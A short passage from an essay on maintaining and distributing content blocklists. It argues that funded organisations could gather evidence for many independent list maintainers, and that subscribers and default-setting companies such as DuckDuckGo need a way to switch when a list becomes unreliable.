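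The two approaches can be combined. A few funded organisations could collect reports, archive the evidence and distribute the files, while many maintainers use that evidence to make their own lists. This would reduce duplicated work and still give subscribers different judgments to choose from.

Subscribers also need to be able to move when a list changes hands. If laylavish's list became unreliable, each person who had installed it would have to notice and find a replacement, and many never would. A company that sets the default, such as DuckDuckGo, has a great deal of power over what people see, but it could also protect all its users at once by switching to a copy of the list.
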